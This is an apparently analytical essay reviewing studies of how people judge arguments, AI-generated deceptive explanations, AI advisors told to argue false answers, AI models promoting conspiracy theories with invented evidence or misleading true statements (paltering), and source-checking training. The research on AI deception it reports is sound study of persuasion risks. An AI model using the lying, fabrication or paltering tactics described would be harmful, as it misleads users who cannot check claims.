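Someone who is 98% sure of each of the three premises of a valid argument should be at least 94% sure of the conclusion, because the three doubts of 2% add up to 6%. If they are 98% sure of two premises but only 50% sure of the third, that minimum falls to 46%. For a reader who is 50% sure of all three, the doubts add up to 150%, so the argument sets no minimum, even if the reader is certain that it is valid.

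This can mislead people who check only what they can. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical chatbot that defends the claim that vaccine production is the leading cause of the climate crisis. The chatbot says that manufacturers use lyophilisation (freeze-drying) and chromatography (a way of separating substances), and that these processes release carbon monoxide and worsen global warming. A reader who looks them up will find that vaccine manufacturers do use both. That may make the explanation seem more trustworthy, but there is no evidence that either process contributes significantly to greenhouse gas emissions.

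Finding a flaw in an argument's logic doesn't show whether its conclusion is true either. One argument that Fernandez-Duque and colleagues gave their students was that all unemployed people are poor and Bill Gates is not unemployed, so Bill Gates is not poor. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow, because the premises allow people with jobs to be poor. A reader who finds a technical argument invalid has reason to ignore it, but should then believe whatever they would have believed without it. If they take every bad argument as proof that its conclusion is false, they will reject true claims that were argued badly.

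People often fail even at checks that need no specialist knowledge. The students judged eight arguments about familiar things, in which the valid conclusions contradicted common knowledge and the invalid ones agreed with it. One valid argument began with the premise that everything smoked is good for the health and concluded that cigarettes are. Students judged about six of the eight correctly in the first three experiments. In the fourth, which was online, they averaged 4.1, when guessing would give 4. What people know about the world can interfere with judging whether a conclusion follows. An unfamiliar technical argument avoids this problem, but the reader must distinguish its terms and may misunderstand them.

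### False explanations from an AI system

Danry and colleagues tested how explanations affect belief when an AI system is wrong. Their 589 American participants each judged 20 statements, either news headlines or trivia, on a scale from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). After each judgment, they received feedback from an AI system and could change their answer. Some participants saw only a true-or-false label, while others also saw an explanation. Each participant received honest feedback on some statements and deceptive feedback on others.

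GPT-3, a language model now several generations old, wrote the explanations by completing the sentence "This is true because" or "This is false because". The researchers selected the explanations that stayed closest to the headline and were least repetitive, so the experiment tested some of the model's better attempts. They also broke each explanation into its premises and conclusion to decide whether it was valid.

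The main results concern headlines. A deceptive label from an AI system, with no explanation, raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points (p = .009) and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. Most of the effect therefore came from the label, and participants often accepted the AI system's verdict even when it gave no reasons.

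Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. They suggest that false explanations may be more novel or emotional. A simpler possibility is that ratings had more room to move after deceptive explanations. Someone who first rates a false headline 2 out of 5 can lower the rating by only one point after an honest explanation, but can raise it by three after a deceptive one. Since people often have some idea of the truth before they receive feedback, this could produce at least part of the difference. The researchers also had not originally planned to make this comparison.

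When a deceptive explanation supported a false headline, people believed the headline 0.35 points less if the explanation was invalid than if it was valid (p = .02). This is about as much as the explanations had added to belief, so an invalid explanation seems to have been little more persuasive than none. But people who rejected the reasoning could still be influenced by the label. For true headlines, the estimate was almost the same (−0.31) but not significant (p = .13). The two estimates are too close to establish a difference, although Danry and colleagues conclude that validity matters more when a deceiver defends a falsehood than when it attacks a truth.

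The researchers recommend teaching people to recognise invalid arguments. Their results give this some support, since participants apparently noticed bad reasoning without training. However, they didn't test whether training helps, and such training couldn't help people detect false explanations that were logically valid.

People with higher CRT scores were not significantly more resistant to the deception, with or without an explanation. In studies without AI feedback, they are usually better at telling true headlines from false ones. Danry and colleagues suggest that participants may have deferred to the AI system, or that the explanations contained unfamiliar facts that reflection did little to help them judge. The CRT had only three questions, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

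When people received deceptive explanations, those who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about a headline's topic believed false headlines slightly more (a coefficient of 0.18, p = .02). But the researchers did not objectively test what people knew. Participants also rated their knowledge after seeing the feedback, and a clear explanation may have made them feel well informed, as the popular articles did in Scharrer's study. The result is a reason to be wary of confidence in one's own knowledge, but it does not show whether people who really understood a topic would have resisted the deceptive explanations.

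The experiment probably understates what newer models can do. *Rethinking Explainable AI* (Masters, Gallagher and colleagues, 2025) also shows in a user study that explanations of AI systems can deceive people. But the larger change since GPT-3 is in the quality of the arguments, which affects how much a reader can gain by looking for flaws.

Suppose a reader who knows nothing about a subject rejects every argument with a visible flaw and accepts the rest. If 10% of the arguments for true claims and 40% of those for false claims have visible flaws, the reader accepts 90% of the true claims and 60% of the false ones. This gives a d′ of 1.03, which is respectable discernment without any knowledge of the subject. If a better model then writes the arguments for the false claims, and only 10% of these have visible flaws, the reader can apply the same rule just as carefully but will accept 90%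 of both kinds of claim, giving a d′ of zero.

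## AI arguments on questions the audience cannot check

A reader who rejects only visibly flawed arguments can't tell true claims from false ones when both are argued equally well. Conversations with AI systems come close to this situation when people are unsure of the answer. The usual measure is the truth advantage, which is how much more often a persuader succeeds when arguing for a true claim than for a false one.

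### An advisor with an assigned answer

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments that used 30 questions, each with two possible answers. Fifteen questions were about physics, six about probability, five about general facts and four about logic. One was which way a helium balloon moves inside a car that accelerates forward. It moves forward, because the heavier air shifts towards the back. In the first experiment, people got 49% of the questions right, about what they would have scored by guessing.

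Participants answered all 30 questions, rated their confidence in each answer, and then discussed five of the questions with an advisor in text chats of up to five minutes. The advisor was usually GPT-4.5 or GPT-5, OpenAI models that are older than today's leading systems. The researchers told it to argue for an assigned answer and allowed it to lie. Participants knew only that the advisor might not always be correct.

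In the first four conversations, the advisor was always right for some participants and always wrong for others. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, while others received no feedback. The table shows how many participants adopted the advisor's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Experiment | Feedback | Average confidence beforehand | Advisor had always been right | Advisor had always been wrong |
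|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 21% | 95% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 23% | 90% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 95% | 67% | 21% |
| 3 | No | 95% | 38% | 48% |

People relied much less on an advisor that had misled them four times when they received feedback. Without feedback, an advisor that had always been wrong was about as persuasive as one that had always been right. In the third experiment, the fifth question was the one the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence. An advisor that had been wrong in every earlier conversation still talked people out of that answer almost half the time.

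The no-feedback comparison in the third experiment involved only 97 people. Given the usual margin of error, the real difference could range from about 30 points in favour of the unreliable advisor to about 10 points in favour of the reliable one. A good record could therefore have a small benefit, but a large one is unlikely, especially as the second experiment found almost identical figures for the two advisors.

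In the second experiment, people without feedback thought the unreliable advisor had been wrong more often than the reliable one, with average ratings of 4.0 and 3.0 on a seven-point scale. They also rejected more of its answers during the first four conversations. Yet in the fifth, they trusted it just as much as the reliable one. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the advisor was unreliable.

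The participants in the first three experiments were American undergraduates, who gained nothing by being right and had no personal stake in which way a balloon moves. People might check an argument more carefully if it concerned their health or savings, but they often wouldn't get prompt feedback in those cases either.

### When the truth has an advantage

In many of the conversations, an advisor that had always been right was right again, so the effect of a true answer was mixed with the effect of the advisor's record. To measure the effect of truth separately, the researchers pooled the first conversations from all four experiments and the final conversations from the three experiments in which chance decided whether the advisor defended a true answer. The pool included 677 conversations in which an AI system disagreed with the participant. The AI system persuaded participants 81% of the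 time when its answer was true and 71% when it was false (p = .011).

That 10-point gap measures discernment because it is the hit rate minus the false alarm rate for the answers the advisor defended. The gap depended heavily on how confident listeners were beforehand. The table also gives d′, calculated from the percentages. The rows for listeners with 50% and 90% confidence come from the researchers' statistical model.

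| Persuader | Listeners | Accepted a true answer | Accepted a false answer | Truth advantage | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | All 677 conversations | 81% | 71% | 10 points | 0.32 |
| AI system | 50% confident | 83% | 82% | 1 point | 0.04 |
| AI system | 90% confident | 77% | 60% | 17 points | 0.49 |
| GPT-5 | Experiment 4, final conversation | 78% | 63% | 15 points | 0.44 |
| Another participant | Experiment 4, final conversation | 65% | 33% | 32 points | 0.83 |

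Suppose 100 people are each 50% confident in their answers, and half of them are right. After an AI system argues against each person's answer, 9 of the 50 who were right still are, and about 41 of the 50 who were wrong have switched to the truth. Most people have changed their minds, but the group is still about 50% accurate. If everyone had started out 90% confident, about 58 of the 100 would have ended up right.

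The answers in the first experiment also show that the conversations made people much more confident but no more accurate. On the final question, accuracy was 51% before the conversation and 47% after it, while average confidence rose from 21% to 76%.

The truth advantage also seems to depend on people being given reasons. In the third experiment, some participants saw only a one-line hint that stated the assigned answer was correct, without giving reasons. Hints were much less persuasive than conversations in the final trial (17% against 42%), although Danry and colleagues' participants often accepted an AI system's bare verdict on a headline. In the earlier trials without feedback, participants who disagreed with a hint accepted it 25% of the time when it was true and 32% when it was false, compared with 81% and 48% for conversations. Hints therefore showed no sign of a truth advantage.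 The size of the advantage for conversations is uncertain, because the gap was much smaller in the first conversation (65% against 59%). Unlike a hint, a conversation gives people reasons to compare with what they know, and defending a false answer sometimes requires reasons that don't hold together.

Sometimes the AI system detected this before the participant did. It abandoned its assigned position in 8% of the conversations where that position was false, but in only one of 1,467 where it was true. Almost half of these concessions came from a single question, about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10. The system had to argue that the jar was half full on day 5, when the answer is day 9, and it conceded 54% of the time. The question is a version of the lily-pad puzzle from the Cognitive Reflection Test, and anyone can check the answer by halving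 the full jar. Without the 12 conversations in the pooled sample that ended in a concession, the truth advantage falls from 10 points to 8 and is just short of significant (p = .053), while the effect of confidence on it becomes slightly stronger.

People seem to be worse than AI systems at defending falsehoods. In the fourth experiment, some participants took the AI system's place and argued for the assigned answer. In the final conversation, they persuaded their partner 65% of the time when defending the truth and 33% when defending a falsehood. The gap for GPT-5 was smaller and not quite significant (p = .060). The two gaps did not differ reliably (p = .271), so the experiment doesn't establish that the truth has a larger advantage when people argue than when an AI system does.

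The human persuaders had the most trouble arguing for false answers they didn't believe. When they argued against an answer they had chosen, they succeeded 74% of the time if the new answer was true and 26% if it was false. When they argued for their own answer, the figures were 56% and 43%. They also lacked the knowledge to defend the truth well. When their assigned answer was true, they made false statements (for example, that helium makes a balloon defy gravity) in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5.

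### Knowledge, confidence and willingness to think

Jones and colleagues also looked for traits that made people harder to persuade. In the first three experiments, people who scored one standard deviation higher on need for cognition had a persuasion rate about 3.9 percentage points lower. After correction for the number of traits tested, this result fell just short of significance (p = .054), but the matching result for changes in confidence remained significant (p = .009). People who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability were not significantly more resistant than others (p = .40 for the three subjects together). The researchers suggest that expertise may protect people less than a willingness to think carefully about the argument does.

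This is weak evidence against the value of knowledge. Participants rated their own expertise, and only 3% of the ratings were "advanced". The ratings also had little to do with how well people answered. Each extra unit of self-rated expertise raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.07, which is less than 2 percentage points from a starting point of 50%. The ratings therefore can't show how real experts would respond to a false argument.

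The analysis of need for cognition also did not separate resistance to falsehoods from resistance to persuasion in general, because it counted every successful persuasion, whether the advisor's answer was true or false. Someone who never changed their mind would look highly resistant but would reject every correction too. To show that willingness to think protects people from falsehoods in particular, the researchers would need to find that it widened the gap between how often true and false answers persuaded people.

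They did find that the gap widened with confidence. As confidence rose from 50% to 90%, the estimated rate of persuasion fell from 82% to 60% among people who were right, but only from 83% to 77% among people who were wrong. This suggests that knowledge matters, because if confidence only made people stubborn, those who were wrong would have become as resistant as those who were right. Those who were right probably knew something that counted against the false argument. The advisor may also have had better arguments for true answers, which would have helped it persuade the people who were wrong.

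Confidence is only a rough guide to knowledge. Of the answers that people held with at least 90% confidence, 45% were wrong. If everyone who didn't know an answer had guessed at random between two options, people would have known only 10% of these answers (0.10 + 0.90/2 = 0.55), and fewer than one in five of the confident correct answers would have come from knowledge. The real share is probably higher, because many of the questions have a wrong answer that seems right. Still, many of the people who were confident and right probably didn't know why they were right. The estimate that an AI system can talk 60% of such people out of a true answer is therefore weak evidence about how it would fare with a physicist who understands the balloon.

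### Arguments for and against conspiracy theories

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 3,996 Americans, using claims that matter more to people than claims about balloons. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated its truth from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people whose ratings fell between 25 and 75. An AI system then argued for or against the theory. A fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false.

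The first study used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, with instructions that allowed it to invent evidence. Arguing for a theory raised belief by 13.6 points, and arguing against one lowered it by 12.1. The two effects did not differ significantly in size (p = .23). This fits Jones and colleagues' estimate of almost no truth advantage among people with moderate confidence, although the two studies measured confidence differently.

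The second study used the standard version of GPT-4o, and the third used the same version with an instruction to make only accurate and truthful arguments. An AI fact-checker with web access scored the claims in each conversation from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). The table counts claims that scored below 40 as false.

| Version of GPT-4o | Side argued | Change in belief | Average accuracy of claims | False claims |
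|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without safeguards | For the theory | +13.6 | 65.0 | 26.5% |
| Without safeguards | Against | −12.1 | 77.2 | 11.8% |
| Standard | For the theory | +11.9 | 67.5 | 22.8% |
| Standard | Against | −12.9 | 87.0 | 4.5% |
| Told to be accurate | For the theory | +4.55 | 85.6 | 5.9% |
| Told to be accurate | Against | −10.98 | 89.9 | 4.0% |

In the first two studies, the case for the theory was clearly less accurate than the case against it, but participants did not rate it lower for this. In the first study, they gave the AI system that promoted the theory 6.15 out of 10 for giving them new information, compared with 5.14 for the one that argued against it. They also thought its arguments were stronger (4.11 against 3.84 out of 5), and their trust in AI rose more. They may have liked an AI system that agreed with their suspicions. But invented evidence is also bound to be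 new to people, and they had no way to tell it from real evidence they had not seen before.

In the first study, though, arguments for the truth more often produced large changes in belief. Of the people who heard arguments against their theory, 16% changed their rating by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. Costello and colleagues suggest that the truth may have an advantage when people change their minds completely. But part of the difference could come from the scale. A rating can rise by 40 points only if it starts at 60 or below, and can fall by 40 only if it starts at 40 or above. The average starting rating was 55, so more people probably had room for a large fall than for a large rise.

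People also gave up their new beliefs readily. After the AI system had promoted a theory, participants had a new conversation that corrected its false claims. In the first study, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its original level. Participants seem to have followed the latest evidence they received.

The fourth study tested four newer models with their normal safeguards in place and permission to invent evidence. When arguing for the theory, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. Of the claims supporting the theory, 41% were false for Claude, 82% for Grok and 89% for Gemini, so the most persuasive model had the smallest share of false claims. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories or argued against them, and belief fell by 14.0 points.

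Participants in the fourth study also wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation. Arguments against the theory changed what people were willing to post far more than arguments for it did, even though both changed private belief. People may be more careful about what they claim in public, but the researchers measured only what participants said they would post.

### Misleading people with true statements

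Telling GPT-4o to be accurate reduced its success in promoting conspiracy theories by more than half and made little difference to its success in arguing against them. Some of the reduction came from the approximately 15% of cases in which it failed to argue for the theory at all, despite its instructions, often because it set out the facts and then argued against the theory. Belief in the theory fell by an average of 14.4 points in these conversations.

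Costello and colleagues attribute the reduction largely to this non-compliance, but their figures suggest that weaker arguments mattered at least as much. When the model did argue for the theory, the effect was about 7.6 points, or 64% of the 11.9 points in the second study. That drop of about 4.3 points is larger than the further drop of about 3 points, to 4.55, when the other conversations are included.

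The remaining effect came from conversations in which 94% of the claims were not false. Misleading people with statements that are each true is called paltering. For example, someone selling encryption software might say that a 128-bit key is twice as long as a 64-bit key, and that an attacker has to get every bit right. A reader who looks up each statement will find that it is correct, but together they suggest that the longer key is twice as hard to guess. The reader would reach a different conclusion if the seller added that every extra bit doubles the number of possible keys.

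According to Costello and colleagues, the AI system misled people in similar ways, by stressing suggestive facts, leaving out context and placing true claims side by side so that they implied something false. Even in the most accurate quarter of conversations in the first two studies, belief in the theory rose by 10.7 and 11.5 points, almost as much as in those studies overall. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and the most accurate conversations may have been about theories with more true facts in their favour. Still, lies are unlikely to explain most of the effect, because conversations with few of them raised belief almost as much.

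An AI system that is free to lie has little reason to palter, which means to mislead with true statements. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, persuaders made misleading statements without also making false ones in only 1.4% of conversations. A rule against false statements prohibits lying, the easier method of deception, but still allows paltering, which is harder to detect.

### The facts that persuaders supply

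People reason from the facts they have, and a persuader can supply those facts. Suppose an AI system tells the lawyer, who doubted the claim about encryption keys, that her comparison with combination locks fails because the bits of a key, unlike the wheels of a lock, can be tested one at a time. This is false for any sound cipher, but it answers her objection, because if bits could be tested separately, doubling their number would roughly double the work of finding the key.

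In De Neys's formula, her uncertainty was 0.80, high enough to make her deliberate. If the AI system's explanation raises the strength of "true" to 0.85 and lowers that of "false" to 0.25, her uncertainty falls to 0.40 and she stops deliberating. She has reasoned carefully but reached the wrong answer, because the premise that settled the matter for her was false. The cryptographer would have rejected it immediately.

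On this account, an AI system should be much less persuasive if it can't offer facts. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested this with people who believed a conspiracy theory. In the first experiment, which had 1,290 participants, an ordinary conversation with GPT-4 lowered belief by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale. When the researchers told the model to persuade without evidence or reasoning, it used stories and appeals to feeling, and belief dropped by only 3.8 points. It made no detectable difference whether the model was instructed to inform people rather than persuade them, or whether people knew beforehand that it would try to change their minds.

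The experiment shows that people who held a mistaken belief responded much more to evidence and reasoning than to sympathy. It can't show which kind of content mattered most, because the instruction to avoid facts removed several at once, including sources, specific details and logical arguments. The experiment also didn't involve false facts.

The number of facts in an argument also affects how persuasive it is. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people argue for positions on British policy in text conversations. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters who had spent about eight hours preparing. The researchers then limited an AI system to the debaters' pace and message length, which cut the claims it made per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Its effect fell by 4.2 points,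 and it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the differences in how persuasive the groups were, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Both figures describe group averages, and predicting how one person will respond to one conversation is much harder. But they suggest that false claims contributed to persuasion along with true ones. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) also found that inaccurate claims added no significant persuasion beyond what the total number of claims explained. In both studies, false claims seem to have persuaded people about as well as true ones, and a persuader willing to use them can always invent more.

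One result seems to contradict this emphasis on quantity. When Costello, Pennycook and Rand told GPT-4 to be brief, it wrote about half as many words and made 17.7 claims per conversation instead of 26.2, but it was no less persuasive. The two findings are compatible if persuasion depends on the logarithm of the number of claims, which is how Hackenburg and colleagues analysed it. Their AI system lost 4.2 points when its claims fell from 37 to 12, so the expected loss from the smaller cut is:

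4.2 × ln(26.2/17.7) / ln(37/12) ≈ 1.5 points

Costello, Pennycook and Rand could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points, so they would probably have missed a loss this small. The estimate is rough, because policy opinions and conspiracy theories may respond differently to extra claims.

Listeners in the policy conversations could hardly tell when the facts were wrong. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether listeners felt the persuader had lied or made things up (r = 0.05). Inaccurate claims, like accurate ones, were associated with listeners feeling they had learned a lot. Costello and colleagues explain their own results in the same way, arguing that people can't check claims during a conversation and so respond to anything that looks like a fact.

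It is less certain that people reflect on these facts. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that each claim might add a little weight, or that a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person. People might also take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case without thinking much about any of them, which would be closer to fluency than to reflection. The long, rapid messages may also have left people less time to think of objections. Beliefs that people adopt without much thought tend to fade faster, but the AI systems' effect did not fade faster than the human persuaders'. Five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4 and was no longer detectable.

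The AI systems' lead over human persuaders was smaller among people who knew more about the issue. It was 7.0 points at the 25th percentile of knowledge and 5.4 at the 75th. AI systems supply more facts than people do, and those facts probably make less difference to someone who already knows some. However, the comparison doesn't show how far knowledge reduced the AI systems' total effect, or whether it helped people reject false claims.

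If people reflect on the facts they receive, thoughtful people may be easier to persuade when the evidence is good. Costello, Pennycook and Rand reanalysed an earlier experiment in which an AI system argued against conspiracy theories. Among people who scored one standard deviation higher on actively open-minded thinking, a willingness to revise beliefs in response to evidence, belief fell by 3.7 points more. They took the open-mindedness questionnaire about 12 days after the conversation, so some may have described themselves as open-minded because they had changed their minds.

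In Jones and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, people who liked effortful thinking were harder to persuade. This may be because the two questionnaires measure different habits. It may also be because the AI system in the conspiracy experiment argued for the truth, whereas Jones and colleagues' advisor often argued for a falsehood. Thoughtful people might follow good evidence and resist bad evidence, which would explain both results, but they might equally follow any evidence they cannot refute. The studies in which AI systems promoted conspiracy theories come closest to testing this. More educated participants' beliefs changed slightly less, but this result combines changes towards the theories with changes away from them, so it doesn't show whether education made people better at telling real evidence from invented.

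## Source checks, searches and warnings in place of knowledge

People who can't tell real evidence from invented evidence can still judge other things that tend to go with the truth, such as who makes a claim, what others say about it, or which techniques it uses to persuade. A cue like this helps only if it is more common in false claims than in true ones, or the reverse. The ratio between the two determines how far a reader's opinion should move:

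odds of falsehood after seeing the cue = odds before × (share of false claims with the cue ÷ share of true claims with the cue)

Suppose a reader thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, then notices that it is written to frighten her. If 30% of false claims and 10% of true ones are written this way, the probability that the claim is false rises from 50% to 75%. If 30% of true claims are also written this way, the probability stays at 50%, and noticing the frightening language doesn't help her judge the claim.

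| Method | What the reader judges | Skill it needs | When the cue fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the source | Who is behind the claim | Finding out who runs a site and knowing which outlets to trust | A good source makes a mistake, or a bad one is right |
| Searching for the claim | What others say about it | Choosing search words and recognising reliable results | Only unreliable sites discuss the claim |
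| Looking for persuasion strategies | How the claim tries to convince | Recognising a strategy without taking it as proof of falsehood | True claims use the strategy too, or a false claim avoids it |

### Why historians did worse than fact-checkers

In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched 10 historians with PhDs, 10 professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates judge live websites. The participants thought aloud and could look up anything online.

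In one task, participants compared articles about bullying from two medical groups with similar names. The American Academy of Pediatrics has about 64,000 members. The American College of Pediatricians, which broke away from the Academy in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples, has between 200 and 500. All 10 fact-checkers considered the Academy more reliable. Five historians wouldn't commit to either group, and 60% of the students preferred the College.

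Another task used an article on minimumwage.com, which argued that paying Danish wages in the United States would raise food prices and cause job losses. A public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels created the site, which describes itself as the project of a nonpartisan research institute. The firm also created the institute.

| Group | Score on the College's site (0 to 2) | Time before leaving the College's page | Score on minimumwage.com (0 to 4) | Found the public relations firm |
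|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checkers | 2.0 | 32 seconds | 3.3 | 100% |
| Historians | 0.7 | 88 seconds | 1.3 | 60% |
| Students | 0.16 | 100 seconds | 0.52 | 40% |

The times exclude two historians and nine students who never left the page. The last column includes people who found the firm only after being prompted to look for the site's backers.

The fact-checkers did better because they spent little time on the page. They opened new tabs to read about the organisation on other sites, a practice Wineburg and McGrew call lateral reading. One fact-checker left the College's page after eight seconds, searched for its name, and had an accurate picture of the group in under two minutes.

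Most historians studied the article instead. Seven of the 10 commented on its references, and several saw its citations of journals such as *Pediatrics* as a reason to trust it. But a reference shows only that a source exists. Francis Collins, a former director of the US National Institutes of Health, had complained that the College quoted his book out of context. Some historians also searched badly. One typed the name of minimumwage.com with a space in it and got a page of results from the organisation she was trying to investigate.

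The fact-checkers' success came from more than speed. When asked to find out who had paid for a lawsuit, the students were fastest, averaging 1 minute 42 seconds to the fact-checkers' 2 minutes 8 seconds, but they often clicked on the first result and accepted a partisan site's answer. The fact-checkers read through the results before choosing one, then confirmed the answer elsewhere. They scored 3.6 out of 4, compared with 2.3 for the students.

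Lateral reading therefore replaces knowledge of the subject with knowledge of outlets and search engines, which can help with technical subjects. Education Week (2023) gives the example of the International Life Sciences Institute, a nutrition research group with food industry backing. Readers could not learn from its website that the chocolate maker Mars had left the group because it did not want to take part in "advocacy-led studies".

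The groups were small, and two historians worked much like the fact-checkers. Participants also scored higher for identifying who was behind a site, which is what lateral reading reveals. They did not have to work out whether higher wages raise food prices. The study therefore measured how well people judge sources, which is only a partial guide to how well they tell true claims from false ones, because a lobbying firm can publish a correct figure.

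### Teaching people to leave the page

In *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues turned the fact-checkers' habits into six lessons for high school students. One lesson shows how a page's appearance can lead readers to distrust a good source or trust a bad one. The Against Malaria Foundation, a well-respected charity, has a plain website with a .com address and prominent requests for money. Joseph Mercola, who sells dietary supplements, is a physician with more than 280,000 Twitter followers, but the US Food and Drug Administration has repeatedly warned him about illegal health claims.

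Half of the roughly 500 students in the trial took the lessons, and the rest had their usual government classes. *It doesn't take long to learn how to spot misinformation online* (Andrews, 2022) reports that students who took the lessons roughly doubled their scores but still earned only half the possible points. Edutopia puts their gain at 71%, compared with 25% for the other students. If both groups started level, students who took the lessons finished with scores about 37% higher than the others' (1.71/1.25).

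Other trials found more modest benefits. *Judging a text by its author* (Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner, 2025) combined 64 controlled studies of training in source checks and found an average benefit of 0.42 standard deviations, which would put the average trained person ahead of about 66% of untrained people. Lateral reading had the largest effects of the four approaches compared. But results varied so much that a new study could plausibly find anything from a loss of 0.33 to a gain of 1.17 standard deviations.

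*Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* (2026) tested 2,666 adults in Germany. Some learned lateral reading to judge news outlets, and others learned to search for evidence about specific claims. Both methods improved discernment slightly, though some of the gains could have been due to chance. Two weeks later, discernment had risen in every group, including the one without training, and the groups no longer differed reliably.

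Untrained people's improvement is a reason to be cautious about simple before-and-after comparisons. Wineburg (2025), in *College students are bombarded by misinformation*, reports that 3,488 students scored 18% higher at the end of a semester that included 150 minutes of online lessons. Some of that gain may have come from the rest of the course or from having taken a similar test before. The effects of short lessons may also fade. Uppsala University's *Source criticism in school requires more than isolated interventions* (2025) describes a study of 459 Swedish students in which short lessons had no long-term effect on the students' ability to tell credible news from misleading news.

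### Searching for the claim

Many guides advise people to look up a doubtful story. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, tested this advice in five experiments between 2019 and 2021. They asked Americans whether the central claims of popular articles from mainstream and low-quality outlets were true, usually within two or three days of publication. Six professional fact-checkers judged the same articles, and their most common verdict counted as the right answer.

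The first and fifth experiments compared people who were told to search online with people who were not. In the others, the same people judged an article before and after searching. The table shows how searching changed the share of articles that people called true, in percentage points. The last column shows the change in discernment, which is the change for true articles minus the change for false ones.

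| Experiment | False or misleading articles | True articles | Change in discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Recent news | +5.7 | +7.2 | +1.5 |
| 2. Recent news, same people before and after | +7.1 | +2.1 (not significant) | −5.0 |
| 3. The same articles, months later | +6.6 | +4.7 | −1.9 |
| 4. COVID-19 news | +6.7 | +3.0 (not significant) | −3.7 |
| 5. Recent news, with Google results recorded | +10.7 | +15 | +4 |

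Searching raised belief in false articles in every experiment. In the first, belief rose from roughly 30% to 36%. In the second, 17.6% of people who had correctly rejected a false article called it true after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly accepted one then called it false.

The effect of searching on discernment is less clear. Discernment rose in two experiments and fell in three, and most of these differences are within the margin of error. Searching consistently raised overall belief, because people often found other pages that repeated the story, whether or not it was true.

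The fifth experiment recorded what Google showed people. Of those who looked up a false article, 38% saw at least one unreliable news site in the top ten results, compared with 15% of those who looked up a true one. Searching raised belief in false articles among people who got at least 10% unreliable results, but made no difference among those who saw only very reliable sites. This fits the theory of data voids, which are topics where searches return mostly unreliable pages because reliable outlets haven't covered them. But people chose their own search words, and those who got poor results may have differed in other ways.

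Search results depended heavily on the words people used. When people pasted in the headline or web address of a false article, 77% of searches returned an unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. For an article that warned of an "engineered famine", searches that included the word "engineered" returned unreliable sites 63% of the time, while searches for the famine without that word never did. People with weaker digital skills were more likely to paste in the headline.

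The fact-checkers agreed only moderately (0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). When Aslett and colleagues kept only the articles whose verdict would have stood if one fact-checker had voted differently, the effect was in the same direction but was no longer statistically significant in two of the four experiments they rechecked.

Searching doesn't always backfire. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people found false videos less credible after an internet search, and their average rating of the videos' content fell from 2.2 to 1.9. The German trial found no sign of harm from teaching people to search for evidence. The danger seems greatest when a story is new, reliable outlets have ignored it and people search using the story's own wording.

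Finding good pages may not be enough to judge a technical claim. People from outside the field who answered GPQA's science questions could use the whole web and still scored only a little above chance.

An AI assistant can do some of this work by reading the pages and giving a verdict. If it calls 90% of true claims and 10% of false claims true, someone who always follows it will have a d′ of 2.56, even if they know nothing about the subject. But they will also repeat its mistakes, and a user who can't check the claim usually can't tell when the assistant is wrong. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* cites a 2024 study by DeVerna and colleagues, which found that fact-checks from a language model can make people worse at telling true headlines from false ones.

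### Warnings about persuasion strategies

A reader can also look at the persuasion tactics in a claim, ignoring its source and the facts. The playbook study built a briefing for this purpose from 214,646 claims that professional fact-checkers had reviewed in 51 languages. An AI model labelled the tactics in each claim, and the researchers sorted these tactics into 13 groups, such as borrowed authority, appeals to fear, conspiracy theories and fabricated information.

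The briefing explains how common each group is and which ones tend to occur together. Conspiracy theories, for example, often come with fabrication and fear. People then practise on three claims and get feedback. The full version also reminds them that a persuasion strategy shows how someone is making a claim and doesn't make the claim false.

The reminder matters because fact-checkers had rated only 4.3% of the claims true. Appeals to authority appear in about 65% of the claims and appeals to fear in 30%, but plenty of true medical advice also appeals to authority. Without knowing how often ordinary true claims use the same strategies, a reader can't calculate how much any one strategy should count.

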